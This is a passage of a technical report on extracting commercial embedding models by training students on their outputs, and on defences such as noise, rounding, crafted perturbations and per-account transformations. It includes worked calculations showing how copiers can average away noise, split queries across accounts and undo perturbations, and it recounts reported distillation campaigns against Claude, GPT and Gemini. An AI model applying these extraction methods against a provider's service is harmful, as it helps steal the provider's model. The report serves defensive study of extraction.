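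The researchers also joined each text's two commercial embeddings into one vector of 4,096 coordinates and trained a BERT large student on the joined vectors. Comparing these vectors amounts to averaging the two services' similarity scores. The joined embeddings themselves averaged 62.6 over the same six collections, compared with 60.2 for OpenAI's and 59.1 for Cohere's.

The student trained on both teachers averaged 57.7, compared with 56.7 for the student of Cohere's model and 55.0 for the student of OpenAI's. It scored higher than both services on only one of the six collections. The second teacher thus added some useful information, but errors in copying lowered the scores more than the second teacher raised them.

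### Why Cohere's model was easier to copy

On MS MARCO, 100,000 pairs from Cohere produced a better copy than 400,000 from OpenAI. Tamber and colleagues conjecture that Cohere built its model from a variant of BERT, which would give it the same backbone as their student models. They note that Cohere's public tokenizer uses BERT's method, and that the model has BERT's limit of 512 tokens and produces vectors as long as those inside BERT large. OpenAI's model has a much higher token limit and longer vectors, so they think it probably has a different origin.

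The clues make a BERT backbone likely, but they don't show that it made copying easier. The teachers also differed in vector length, training data and query handling. A BERT base student has to fit OpenAI's 3,072 coordinates with 768 internal ones, which alone could make the match worse. OpenAI lets customers request shorter vectors, so a copier could repeat the experiment with 1,024 coordinates from each service. Training students from different public backbones on the same vectors would test the conjecture more directly.

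The advantage also depended on the size of the student. With the full training set and a BERT large student encoding both queries and documents, both copies kept the same share of their teacher's BEIR score. With BERT base, the shares were 87% for Cohere's model and 83% for OpenAI's.

Tamber and colleagues recommend that providers start from a backbone that outsiders can't guess and avoid revealing details such as the tokenizer. These measures offer limited protection, since the copy of OpenAI's model worked reasonably well even though its backbone probably didn't match the original's.

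### What the two companies sell now

The experiment's results apply to models released around the start of 2024. OpenAI announced its model in January 2024, in *New embedding models and API updates*. Cohere released its model in November 2023, according to *Cohere Embed Models by Cohere*, a page in LLMReference's directory of AI models.

In late 2026, OpenAI still calls text-embedding-3-large its most capable embedding model and charges the same $0.13 per million tokens. According to CloudPrice's price comparison *Text Embedding 3 Large*, customers who can wait for their results pay half as much. At the lower rate, OpenAI's vectors for the full dataset would cost about $44.

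Cohere's main product has changed more. Its documentation still lists embed-english-v3.0, but its newest models are Embed 5 Pro and Embed 5 Fast, with about 2.4 billion and 1 billion parameters. Cohere says they output 2,048 coordinates by default and accept up to 128,000 tokens. CloudPrice lists them at $0.12 and $0.08 per million tokens, so embedding the same texts would cost about $82 and $54.

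No published experiment appears to have copied Embed 5. The Pro model is about seven times the size of BERT large, and both Embed 5 models accept images and more than 100 languages. There is no reason to expect a student trained only on short English passages to match them on a Korean contract or a scanned invoice. A full copy would need a more varied and probably much larger set of queries, and a student that can process images.

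### Evidence of copying in practice

There seems to be no public report of anyone copying a commercial embedding model for use without the owner's permission. The documented copies come from researchers. Tamber and colleagues told both companies more than a month before publishing and did not release their student models or training code.

The large-scale distillation that AI companies reported in 2026 involved generated text, not embedding vectors. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning, tool use and coding. Constantin later reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) that Anthropic had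 told US senators about nearly 29 million more exchanges. By September, Anthropic's count was close to 200 million across five campaigns, with 151 million attributed to Alibaba, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026).

Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that apparently tried to reproduce the reasoning of its Gemini models in languages other than English. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI reported an operation to extract its models' normally hidden reasoning text. The company linked parts of it to people associated with Moonshot AI but offered no hard evidence, as CyberScoop noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

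The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in a joint advisory in September 2026. The alleged targets are Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, which generate text or images. These reports show that some companies will put great effort into collecting a competitor's outputs, but they provide no evidence about how often anyone copies an encoder or how well regression on embeddings works.

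Copying would be hard to notice, so the lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that it is rare. Anthropic recognised campaigns to copy its models partly from thousands of similar prompts aimed at a few abilities. Someone copying an embedding service can send millions of ordinary passages, as a customer does when setting up a search engine. Someone who has already embedded a large collection for legitimate use may not need to send any more queries.

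Automatic detection might help, but it has not been tested on this problem. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), Liu, Guo and Dong compare each batch of 1,500 queries with a provider's normal traffic. Their detector caught every batch that came entirely from an attacker and raised false alarms on 0.3% of normal batches. It caught 59% of batches in which only 5% of the queries came from an attacker. The attacks targeted language models and text classifiers. On an embedding service, a law firm indexing its archive could send queries that look as unusual as an attacker's.

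Copying may also be rare because it brings little benefit. A company that wants a cheap encoder can download a good one, such as EmbeddingGemma 2, for free. An outsider has a stronger reason to copy a particular encoder if a search engine uses it. With a copy, the outsider could work out privately which wording would raise a page's ranking.

That plan requires knowing which encoder the search engine uses. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) shows how to find out without seeing any vectors. An attacker sends a query to the search system, runs the same query through each candidate encoder on the same public documents, and rules out every candidate that retrieves a different set. Well-chosen queries, including meaningless strings of letters, help separate the candidates quickly. The method works only if the right encoder is among the candidates. Tamber and colleagues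 mention manipulated rankings as a motive for theft but did not test whether a page written to fool a copy would also fool the original.

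## Random noise in the answers: calculation and trials

A provider that can't tell copiers from customers could alter every answer it returns, most simply by adding random noise to each vector. Zero-mean noise does little lasting damage to regression, because minimising squared error averages it out. The copier does need more answers, by an amount that is easy to calculate, but the noise also makes the vectors less accurate for customers.

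### What a student learns from noisy answers

Let the service return f(x) + e, where f(x) is the teacher's true vector and e is the noise. Let b(x) = E[e | x] be the average noise for the input x. The expected squared loss then splits into two parts:

E‖s(x) − f(x) − e‖² = E‖s(x) − [f(x) + b(x)]‖² + E‖e − b(x)‖²

This follows from writing the student's error as (s(x) − f(x) − b(x)) − (e − b(x)) and expanding the square. The expansion contains the two squared lengths above and a multiple of the dot product of the two vectors. For a given input, the first vector is fixed and the second averages to zero, so the dot product also averages to zero.

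The last term does not depend on the student, so training can reduce only the first. If the noise averages to zero for every input, the best student returns f(x), as it would without noise. If the noise has a bias b(x), the best student returns f(x) + b(x).

Suppose the teacher's first coordinate for a sentence is 0.6, and the service adds or subtracts 0.5 with equal probability, so it returns 1.1 or 0.1. If the student returns c, its expected squared error in that coordinate is (c − 0.6)² + 0.25. The best value of c is still 0.6, and the 0.25 remains however good the student is. *Noise2Noise* (2018) uses the same fact to train networks to clean up damaged images, with only other damaged images as targets.

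The leftover 0.25 makes a copy harder to assess, because even a perfect student has a large loss. The copier can still compare students on held-out pairs, since the leftover term is the same for all of them. If the service draws new noise for every request, the copier can also measure that term, the noise variance, by sending some inputs twice and halving the average squared distance between the two answers.

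A constant bias does limited harm. If the service adds 10 to every coordinate, the student learns to do the same. A linear classifier trained on the student's vectors can cancel the offset by changing its constant term. Distances between vectors stay the same, but angles change, so a copier who wants to rank documents by cosine similarity would have to subtract the offset first.

### The cost in queries

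With a limited number of queries, the noise does not average out completely, and linear regression can be used to calculate how much remains. Suppose each output coordinate is a weighted sum of p input features, the copier makes n queries, and the noise in each coordinate has variance σ².

Treat the n noisy answers for one coordinate as a single point in n-dimensional space. The lists of predictions that a student with p weights can make for those n inputs form a p-dimensional subspace, and least squares picks the point in it closest to the noisy answers. The teacher's true answers already lie in the subspace, so the student's error is just the part of the noise that also lies there. Independent noise has variance σ² in every direction, and the subspace has p directions. The total squared error over the n inputs is therefore pσ² on average, which gives

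error per coordinate ≈ σ²p/n

If the noise has variance 1 and a student with 1,000 weights per coordinate is trained on 100,000 queries, the squared error is 1 × 1,000/100,000 = 0.01. The typical error is the square root of this, 0.1, which is a tenth of the typical noise in a single answer. If the provider doubles the noise's standard deviation, its variance rises to 4, and the copier needs 400,000 queries to bring the squared error back to 0.01.

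That derivation covers the inputs the copier has queried. For new inputs, *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) gives the expected error as σ²p/(n − p − 1) when the input features follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. This is 0.0101 in the example, so the simple formula is accurate there, but it fails when n is close to p. With 2,000 queries the error is about 1, as large as the noise variance, and with 1,100 it is about 10. Without noise, 1,000 well-chosen queries would recover the weights exactly, so with noise of variance 1 the copier needs about a hundred times as many queries to reach an error of 0.01.

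A variance of 1 is very large for a unit-length embedding with 768 coordinates, where a typical coordinate is only about 0.036. Noise of about 0.036 in every coordinate is as long as the embedding itself, but with 100 queries per weight, the student's error would have a length of only about 0.1. LEAF's text-search student, trained without noise, had an average error of about 0.3.

A neural student has millions of weights, but pre-training and early stopping restrict what it can learn from the answers, so its parameter count is a poor guide to its error. The relevant p is closer to the number of independent adjustments the student effectively makes. A student with enough freedom can memorise the noise in every stored answer, and extra passes through the same data make this worse because they repeat the same noise. Stopping when the held-out loss starts to rise limits this memorisation.

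Averaging also reduces noise less for rare inputs. If a technical term appears in only ten of the copier's queries, what the student learns specifically about that term depends on ten noisy answers, even if the full set contains a million. Mourtada proves a related result, that linear regression gets harder when some examples influence the fit much more than others.

### Fresh noise and noise fixed per input

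If the service draws fresh noise for every request, a copier can send the same input k times and average the answers, which divides the noise variance by k. Li, Li and colleagues (2020) describe an attack that uses this averaging in *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism*. The attacker repeats each query many times, averages the answers, and then solves for the weights as Tramèr and colleagues did.

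They tested it on logistic regression models behind a defence that randomises answers near the decision boundary. On a mushroom-classification dataset, the similarity between the copied and original models rose from 0.61 with 1,000 queries to 0.88 with 20,000. Results were similar on two other datasets. The linear regression models attacked in the same experiment were unprotected, so those results don't show the effect of noise.

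Li and colleagues blame the constant noise level, so they randomly assign queries to groups that receive different amounts of noise. Varying the amount is not enough by itself, because independent zero-mean noise still averages to zero.

Regression averages out the noise without repeated queries. With n queries in total, the error is about σ²p/n whether the copier sends n different inputs or a smaller set several times each, as long as the smaller set is still much larger than p. Different inputs also give the copier more information about the teacher. Blocking repeated queries would therefore do little to stop a copier who trains on ordinary text.

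For classifiers that return one of two labels, *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) proves a comparable result. If a service gives the wrong label with probability ρ, always below one half, a copier can repeat each query and take the majority answer. This multiplies the number of queries by 8/(1 − 2ρ)² and a logarithmic factor. In one experiment, copying a linear classifier of handwritten digits took 900 queries ($0.09) without noise. When the service flipped 40% of its labels, a different algorithm took 36,546 queries ($3.65).

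That paper also tested a subtler defence, in which the service draws a slightly different classifier for each query. This defeated algorithms that choose each query based on earlier answers, but not ordinary training on a fixed set of queries, which is how regression on embeddings usually works. According to the paper, extending its theorem to real-valued outputs is not straightforward. For squared error, the decomposition above provides much of what that extension needs, provided the noise has zero mean and finite variance.

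A provider can stop an attacker from averaging out the noise over repeated queries by always adding the same noise to the same input. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) does this for a language model's logits. It generates the noise by feeding the model's last hidden vector and a secret key into a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. In the paper's tests, averaging weakened independent noise at around 40 repeats, while the fixed noise remained effective beyond 50.

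The noise must still differ between inputs, because if the service added the same secret vector to every answer, the attacker would face only a constant offset. Boyle and colleagues also rejected noise that depends on the last few tokens of the prompt, because an attacker could end every prompt with the same tokens.

Fixed noise changes the decomposition. Since the noise h(x) is now the same every time, its average for a given input is h(x) itself, and the best possible student would return f(x) + h(x). But no realistic student can predict h(x) for a new input without the key. The expected loss is

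E‖s(x) − f(x)‖² − 2E[(s(x) − f(x))·h(x)] + E‖h(x)‖²

and the middle term is close to zero for any student whose errors are unrelated to the noise. Training therefore still favours f(x), and across different inputs the noise averages out as fresh noise does. A copier might even recover some of the benefit of repetition by adding a space or a full stop to a text, which should barely change the true vector but would produce new noise.

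### Renormalised vectors and other losses

Many services return vectors of length one. If a provider adds noise that is equally strong in all directions and then rescales the result to length one, the average answer still points in the same direction as the teacher's vector, by symmetry, but is shorter. For example, if the noise is as long as the embedding, the average has a length of about 0.7 in a high-dimensional space. A student that also rescales its output to length one would still learn the correct vector.

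Noise that is stronger in some directions can tilt the average once the answers are rescaled to unit length. Suppose the true vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the service adds or subtracts 0.6 in the first coordinate only. The noisy vectors are (1.2, 0.8) and (0, 0.8), and their average is correct. After rescaling, they become (0.83, 0.55) and (0, 1), whose average points about 9 degrees away from the true vector. More queries would not remove this error. Training the copy with cosine loss causes the same problem even if the service does not rescale, because cosine loss does not depend on the length of each noisy answer.

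Clipping has a similar effect. If the true value is 0.9, the noise is plus or minus 0.3, and the service lowers any answer above 1 to 1, the answers are 1 and 0.6, which average 0.8. *Noise2Noise Revisited* (2026) notes this problem for image pixels near the limits of their range.

A student trained with absolute error instead of squared error learns the median of the answers in each coordinate. Gaussian noise has the same mean and median, so both losses lead to the same value, but estimating the median takes about 57% more answers for the same precision. With skewed noise, the two losses can lead to different values. Suppose the service subtracts 0.1 nine times out of ten and adds 0.9 the tenth time. The noise averages to zero, so squared error gives the right value, while absolute error gives a value 0.1 too low.

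Absolute error is better when a service occasionally returns a wildly wrong answer, because such an answer shifts a median much less than a mean. *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression* (2024) corrupted the training targets of four regression datasets and found that absolute error was robust, while performance degraded most with squared error. A provider that doesn't know which loss the copier uses therefore has trouble choosing noise that misleads the copier. A copier who suspects lopsided noise can train a student with each loss and compare the two.

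### Trials on image encoders

Dziedzic and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the vectors of an image encoder trained on CIFAR10. The copier sent 9,000 CIFAR10 test images, trained a student with MSE and then added a linear classifier. The customer trained a small classifier on the service's vectors and had to query the service again for each new image. The table gives both classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR10 for noise with two means.

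| Standard deviation | Customer, mean 0 | Copier, mean 0 | Customer, mean 10 | Copier, mean 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 66.3% | 67.1% | 66.3% |
| 1 | 63.9% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 56.9% |
| 2 | 67.2% | 66.5% | 67.9% | 56.8% |
| 3 | 65.0% | 65.5% | 64.0% | 56.9% |
| 4 | 63.1% | 63.4% | 62.2% | 55.8% |

With zero-mean noise of standard deviation 4, the copier lost 2.9 points and the customer lost 3.6. The noise was probably large compared with the embeddings. Its typical length in 512 coordinates is about 90, while in another of the paper's tests the vectors of a CIFAR10 teacher and an unrelated encoder were 34 apart on average. The calculation would predict the copier's small loss if the noise largely averaged out.

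The results are too uneven to support further conclusions. At a standard deviation of 2, both parties did slightly better than without noise. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest that noise can help training by discouraging overfitting, but differences of a point or two could also be due to chance. Without noise, the copier scored 66.3% here, while an MSE student with the same number and source of queries scored 75.5% in the paper's main comparison, so some detail of the training or evaluation must have differed.

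Noise with a mean of 10 looks like a much better defence than zero-mean noise, but most of the damage seems to come from the constant offset rather than the randomness. At a standard deviation of 1, the copier's accuracy fell to 56.9% and the customer's only to 65.7%. Raising the standard deviation to 4 hardly changed the copier's accuracy. The paper's summary, a drop of up to 10% for the copier and 1% to 2% for customers, fits the mean-10 figures but not the zero-mean ones.

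An ideal student would reproduce the offset, and its linear classifier would cancel it. The student in the trial evidently did not do this, possibly because an offset of 10 in every coordinate dominates the squared error at the start of training, and much of the training then goes into learning a constant.

The copier was also "non-adaptive", so it took no countermeasures. It could have averaged the 9,000 answers in each coordinate and subtracted that average before training. With a standard deviation of 1, random variation in the noise would change the average by only about 0.01. Subtraction would also remove the teacher's own average vector, which a linear classifier does not need. The remaining noise would have a mean of zero, and the zero-mean columns suggest that the copier would then have done almost as well as without noise.

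The table has no row for the offset alone. The copier's score in the top row is the same for both means, which suggests that the researchers applied neither noise nor offset there. Testing an offset of 10 with no randomness would have shown directly how much of the damage the offset caused. Such damage isn't evidence that noise protects the encoder, because a constant offset can only show that a careless copier is easy to disrupt.

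In a third trial, the service replaced a vector with large random noise only if it was very close to one the service had already returned. This targets copiers who send several altered versions of each image. The score of a copier who used a contrastive loss with two versions per image fell from 53.1% to 41.2%, while the customer's score fell from 66.9% to 65.4%. Plain regression requires sending each image only once, so a copier using it would rarely trigger the defence. Detection was also unreliable. At one setting, it missed 35% of the altered pairs and wrongly flagged 12% of unrelated images.

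*Can't Steal?* tested zero-mean noise as a defense against its own contrastive method, Cont-Steal. The teacher was another encoder trained on CIFAR10, and both the queries and the downstream task used STL10 photographs. As the noise level rose from 0 to 10, the copy's accuracy fell from 0.729 to 0.410, while accuracy with the vectors the teacher returned fell from 0.734 to 0.098, no better than guessing among ten classes. Zero-mean noise is not guaranteed to cancel in a contrastive loss, but Cont-Steal queries the teacher again on every pass through the data, so it would get many noisy answers for each photograph.

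These trials cover small image encoders with one or two choices of queries and task. None tested a text encoder, a large query budget, or noise that stays fixed for each input.

### What noise costs customers

A search customer usually embeds each document once and uses that vector for years. If the noise is new on each request, the customer can reduce it by averaging, but cutting its standard deviation to a tenth means paying for 100 embeddings of every document. The results also stop being reproducible. With noise of standard deviation 0.01 in each of 768 coordinates, two embeddings of the same sentence would be about 0.39 apart, which makes duplicates harder to detect. Using the same noise every time an input is submitted makes its embeddings identical, but then the customer can't average the noise away by repeating the request.

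The effect on search follows from the dot product of a noisy query and a noisy document:

(f(q) + e_q)·(f(d) + e_d) = f(q)·f(d) + f(q)·e_d + e_q·f(d) + e_q·e_d

For unit-length vectors and independent noise of standard deviation σ, each of the two middle terms has a standard deviation of σ, and the last term has one of σ² times the square root of the number of coordinates. With 768 coordinates and σ = 0.01, the similarity score varies by about 0.014, which can reorder close matches but leaves most of the ranking intact. With σ = 0.1, the score varies by about 0.31, which would be much larger than the differences between most documents' scores.

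Measurements fit this pattern. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025), a paper on reconstructing texts from their embeddings, cites results for the text encoder GTR. GTR's search score, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed around 0.3 with noise of 0.001 or 0.01 and fell to about zero with noise of 0.1.

Noise harms the copier less than it harms customers, because the copier trains on many answers. Suppose a linear student has 100 queries for each weight. At σ = 0.1, its error in each coordinate is only about 0.01, so the copy could search much better than the original service, and about as well as a service with a tenth of the noise. A neural student might do worse than this calculation suggests, but it would also benefit from training on many answers.

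Noise harms customers who train classifiers less than it harms those who search. Training averages over many noisy vectors, and a classifier needs only enough precision to put an input on the right side of a boundary. But each new input still arrives as a single noisy vector. This difference between uses may help explain why noise affected the customer so little in the trial by Dziedzic and colleagues.

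### Noise and the last layer

Noise also affects the singular-value method, which recovers a language model's hidden width and last layer from its logits. Carlini and colleagues tested this by adding Gaussian noise to logits from GPT-2 and to the logits they recovered from OpenAI's ada and babbage. Repeating a prompt produced the same noise. They then recomputed the last layer and plotted its error at different noise levels. They did not measure how useful the noisy logits would be to customers. Storing each of LLaMA 7B's weights in 8 or 4 bits made no meaningful difference to the recovery of its width.

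Khilar ran a more detailed sweep on an artificial model with a hidden width of 64 and logits of roughly unit size. The attack looks for the largest ratio between one singular value and the next, so the table gives that ratio at the correct position.

| Standard deviation of noise | Width found | Ratio at the 64th value | Error in the recovered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 64 | 24,800 | 0.000003 |
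| 0.001 | 64 | 2,490 | 0.000032 |
| 0.01 | 64 | 248 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 64 | 24.6 | 0.0029 |
| 1 | 64 | 2.56 | 0.036 |

The attack found the width at every noise level, even when the noise was as large as the logits. The width is a whole number, so the method gets it exactly right as long as the largest ratio stays in the right place. Because the weights are real numbers, any noise left in the singular vectors changes them, and their error grew almost in proportion to the noise.

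Boyle and colleagues got a different result for Mistral-7B, a real model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They sent 10,000 prompts and added a fixed amount to a random half of the logits each time. Adding 0.1 left a clear drop at the 4,096th singular value, and adding 0.5 left a slight bend. Adding 1 or 2 hid the width, as did Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.

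A rough calculation explains much of the difference. For N prompts and T tokens, the largest singular value of pure noise is about σ(√N + √T), which is about 280 in the Mistral test when σ is 1. If the true logits also had variance 1 and used all 4,096 directions equally, each of their singular values would be √(NT/4096), also about 280. With only 64 directions, they would be eight times as large and would stand out from the noise. Real models also use some directions much less than others, and those are the first to become indistinguishable from noise.

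The Mistral result depends on the number of prompts. Over enough prompts, independent noise of equal strength adds the same variance to every direction, and the directions that carry the model's signal should rise above that level. A copier who used many more prompts might recover the width despite the noise. Boyle and colleagues warn that additive noise may be vulnerable to more sophisticated averaging.

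They also measured how much accuracy users lose on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. The table includes the KL divergence between the altered and original token probabilities. "Softplus" is a function that compresses low logits but preserves the order of all logits.

| Change to Mistral-7B's logits | MMLU score | KL divergence | Width hidden from the tested attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
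| None | 57.78 | 0 | No |
| Gaussian noise on a quarter of the logits | 55.28 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Gaussian noise on half of the logits | 53.65 | 0.22 | Yes |
| Adding 2 to half of the logits | 49.28 | 0.38 | Yes |
| Softplus, then Gaussian noise on a quarter | 56.55 | 3.27 | Yes |

The softplus version lost only 1.2 points because it mostly preserved the order of the most likely tokens, so a customer who wants only the model's top answer would hardly notice the difference. However, its probabilities were much further from the original ones than those of any other version, and a customer who uses them to judge the model's confidence would get very different numbers.

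The researchers also tried to keep the answers useful by sorting Gaussian noise so that the largest values went to the largest logits, which kept the tokens in order. This failed because the sorted noise alone revealed the hidden width. In terms of the decomposition, sorting gave the noise a bias that depended on the answer, so the noise carried information about the model.

### Formal limits on what answers reveal

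Differential privacy is the best-known mathematical guarantee for noisy answers. A randomised procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if changing one record in the underlying data multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Li and colleagues give the usual recipe for Gaussian noise:

σ ≥ √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) × Δ/ε

Here Δ is the most that one record can change the answer. If removing one training text moves an embedding by at most 0.001, then with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 the service must add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.005 to each coordinate. A search customer could probably tolerate that much noise.

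But this covers only one answer. Taken together, n answers form one long vector, which one record can move √n times as far, so the noise must grow by the same factor. For a million answers, the standard deviation would be about 4.8, nearly fifty times the level at which GTR's search score fell to zero. If the provider kept the noise at 0.01 so that search still worked, the guarantee would cover about four answers.

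Even this demanding guarantee does not cover copying. It limits what the answers reveal about any one training record, but a copier wants the encoder's overall behaviour. A provider could instead add the noise during training and then return any number of exact answers without weakening the guarantee, and a student could copy that encoder as easily as any other. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which proposes a way to mask individual answers, makes the same distinction and treats distillation as outside its protection.

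Someone could redefine the guarantee to hide which encoder produced the answers. Two unit-length vectors can be up to 2 apart, so Δ would be 2. A single answer would then need noise with a standard deviation of about 9.7 in each coordinate, which would make the answers useless to everyone.

Mourtada's lower bound applies directly to copying. For a linear teacher with p unknown weights per coordinate, no training method can guarantee an expected squared error below σ²p/(n − p + 1) per coordinate after n queries, where σ² is the noise variance, if the copier knows nothing else about the weights. A provider could therefore combine noise with a cap on queries. With 1,000 weights per coordinate and a cap of 10,000 queries, no method could guarantee an expected squared error below about 0.11σ² in each coordinate.

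The protection is weak at noise levels that customers can accept. With σ = 0.01 and 768 coordinates, the bound corresponds to an error vector about 0.09 long, and LEAF's student still searched well with an error more than three times as long. A copier could also exceed the cap by opening several accounts. The bound would not apply to a copier who starts from a good public encoder, because they already know much about how similar texts should be arranged.

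## Rounding, truncation, per-user changes and planted signals

Zero-mean noise averages out because a student cannot predict it from the input. If a provider changes each vector in a way that depends on the input, the best student copies the part of the change it can predict and averages the rest over the inputs it treats alike. To spoil a copy or leave a recognisable mark in it, the provider has to make a change the student can predict, and customers receive that change too.

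### Rounding and keeping only the largest coordinates

Suppose four similar sentences have true values of 0.62, 0.64, 0.66 and 0.68 in one coordinate. A service that rounds to one decimal returns 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7. A student that gives all four sentences the same value learns 0.65, the average of both the rounded and the true values.

Rounding does more harm when all of a coordinate's values round to the same number. If a coordinate always lies between −0.05 and 0.05, rounding to one decimal makes it zero every time, so the student learns zero. This would happen to much of a typical text embedding, because the coordinates of a unit-length vector with 768 entries are only about 0.036 in size.

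The service can also keep only the k coordinates with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. If a coordinate is 0.3 for a group of similar images but is among the k largest for only half of them, the student learns the average, 0.15. That is too low, but the student returns it for every image in the group, including those for which the service returned zero, so it can restore some of what the service withheld.

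Liu and colleagues tested both changes, and a crafted perturbation, against StolenEncoder. The copier trained on the altered vectors. The customer trained a traffic-sign classifier on altered vectors and also received altered vectors for new images. The table shows both parties' accuracy with a CIFAR10 teacher that returned 512 coordinates.

| Change to the vectors | Customer | Copier |
|---|---|---|
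| None | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Rounded to one decimal | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Largest 50 coordinates kept | 72.6% | 74.5% |
| Largest 10 coordinates kept | 56.6% | 61.4% |
| Crafted perturbation, length up to 3 | 82.4% | 71.1% |
| Crafted perturbation, length up to 10 | 66.9% | 57.6% |
| Crafted perturbation, up to 0.1 per coordinate | 56.9% | 40.3% |

Rounding to two or three decimals made little difference to customers or copiers. Rounding to one decimal lowered customers' results by 8 to 10 points across the three teachers, although Liu and colleagues describe it as harmless. Copiers' results ranged from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 2.4. Keeping only ten coordinates lowered customers' results by 24 to 32 points and copiers' by 11 to 18. No copy trailed the service by more than two points until five or fewer coordinates remained.

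*Can't Steal?* reports a similar pattern for its contrastive method, Cont-Steal. Rounding had little effect on the copy or the service. Keeping only the largest coordinates hurt the copy more than any other defence in that paper, but it also made the service much less useful.

### Crafted perturbations

To craft the perturbation, the provider trains its own student and then shifts each vector, within a size limit, to make that student's loss as large as possible. With plain squared error and a limit on the shift's length, the best shift points directly away from the student's current output. For example, if the teacher's value is 0.6, the student's is 0.5 and the limit is 0.2, the service returns 0.8. The student's next step is still upwards, which is the right direction, but training now ends at 0.8 instead of 0.6.

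The harm to the copy therefore comes from a wrong target, and only the predictable part of the shifts does lasting damage.

With the CIFAR10 teacher and a limit of 3, this defence made the copier lose 8 points, while the customer gained 2. With the other two teachers, the copier and the customer lost similar amounts. Copiers lost the most, 32 to 39 points, when the change in each coordinate was limited to 0.1, but customers also lost 24 to 30.

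Liu and colleagues also gave the provider an unrealistic advantage. It trained its own student with the copier's loss function, image alterations and training settings, which a real provider would have to guess.

Dziedzic and colleagues analysed a more ambitious version, prediction poisoning, which is intended to turn the student's gradient in the wrong direction. Let e be the difference between the teacher's vector and the student's, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the student's outputs with respect to its weights. Under squared error, a training step moves the weights in the direction Jᵀe. To choose an altered error, e′, for which Jᵀe′ points in a different direction, the provider has to know J and the student's current output.

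A small example shows why a guess can backfire. Let e be (1, 1), and suppose the provider subtracts 3 from the first coordinate, so that e′ is (−2, 1). If a student has one weight per coordinate and derivatives of 1 and 1, the correct step is (1, 1) and the altered step is (−2, 1). Their inner product is −1, so the student moves the wrong way. If the derivatives are instead 1 and 3, the steps are (1, 3) and (−2, 3). Their inner product is 7, so the student still moves broadly towards the teacher.

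The derivatives also change as the student learns, but a copier who stores the vectors uses the same ones throughout training. A perturbation chosen to misdirect the student early in training may not misdirect it later.

To protect customers, the provider must also ensure that the altered vectors produce nearly the same gradient as the true ones when a customer trains a classifier. That gradient depends on the customer's labels and classifier. Dziedzic and colleagues conclude that the provider would need at least two stand-in models, one for the copier's student and one for the customer's classifier, and would have to guess the loss functions, tasks and labels.

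If a provider shifts an embedding perpendicular to the weight vector of one customer's linear classifier, that classifier's scores stay the same, but the scores of another customer's classifier may change. Customers who use the embeddings for search may not train a classifier at all, so preserving classifier scores would not protect their search rankings.

Copiers can also try to reverse the alterations before training. *BESA* partly undid several defences of this kind, raising the accuracy of existing copying methods by up to 24.63%.

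### Different treatment for different accounts

The defence in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* tries to spare customers by adding noise according to how each account uses the service. Each image dataset fills only a small part of the embedding space, so a customer with one task covers less of it than someone copying the whole encoder. B4B divides the space into 4,096 buckets, placing nearby vectors in the same bucket, and tracks the share E that an account's answers have reached. With the paper's settings, the standard deviation of the added noise is

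σ = 10⁻⁶ × (10^(7.5E) − 1)

σ is only about 0.0002 when 30% of the buckets are filled, but it rises to 0.03 at 60% and 1 at 80%. After 50,000 queries, the ordinary image tasks had filled less than 30% of the buckets, while about 100,000 varied ImageNet photographs filled 80%. A σ of about 0.5 was enough to make customers' classifiers no better than guessing.

The table shows accuracy on two downstream tasks. The teacher was a public ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and the copiers' queries were ImageNet photographs.

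| User | Defence | CIFAR10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | None | 90.4% | 75.5% |
| Customer | B4B | 90.2% | 75.0% |
| Copier, 50,000 queries | None | 65.2% | 63.1% |
| Copier, 50,000 queries | B4B | 35.7% | 19.7% |
| Copier, 100,000 queries | None | 68.1% | 61.5% |
| Copier, 100,000 queries | B4B | 12.0% | 20.0% |
| Copier, two accounts of 50,000 | B4B | 39.6% | 23.4% |
| Copier, six accounts of about 16,700 | B4B | 26.6% | 24.3% |

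No other defence here separates the two groups so well. But the copiers trained with InfoNCE rather than squared error, which could average out much of this zero-mean noise, so these results may overstate the protection against regression. With one account, 100,000 queries gave a worse copy on CIFAR10 than 50,000 did, because the later answers were noisier. A copier who noticed this could stop early or give the early answers more weight in the loss.

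B4B also gives each account its own transformation to stop copiers from spreading their queries over several accounts. The transformation may shuffle the embedding's coordinates, add constant coordinates, convert the values to binary, or apply a random affine map, which multiplies the embedding by a matrix and adds a constant vector. A student trained on a single account learns the transformed encoder. If the map is affine and loses no information, a linear classifier works as well on the transformed embeddings as on the originals.

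Pooling outputs from several accounts is harder. Suppose one account returns coordinates in their original order and another swaps the two coordinates of each vector. An input with the vector (0.6, 0.8) returns (0.6, 0.8) from the first account and (0.8, 0.6) from the second. A student trained on both learns the average, (0.7, 0.7). It learns the same average for an input whose true vector is (0.8, 0.6), so it gives both inputs the same output.

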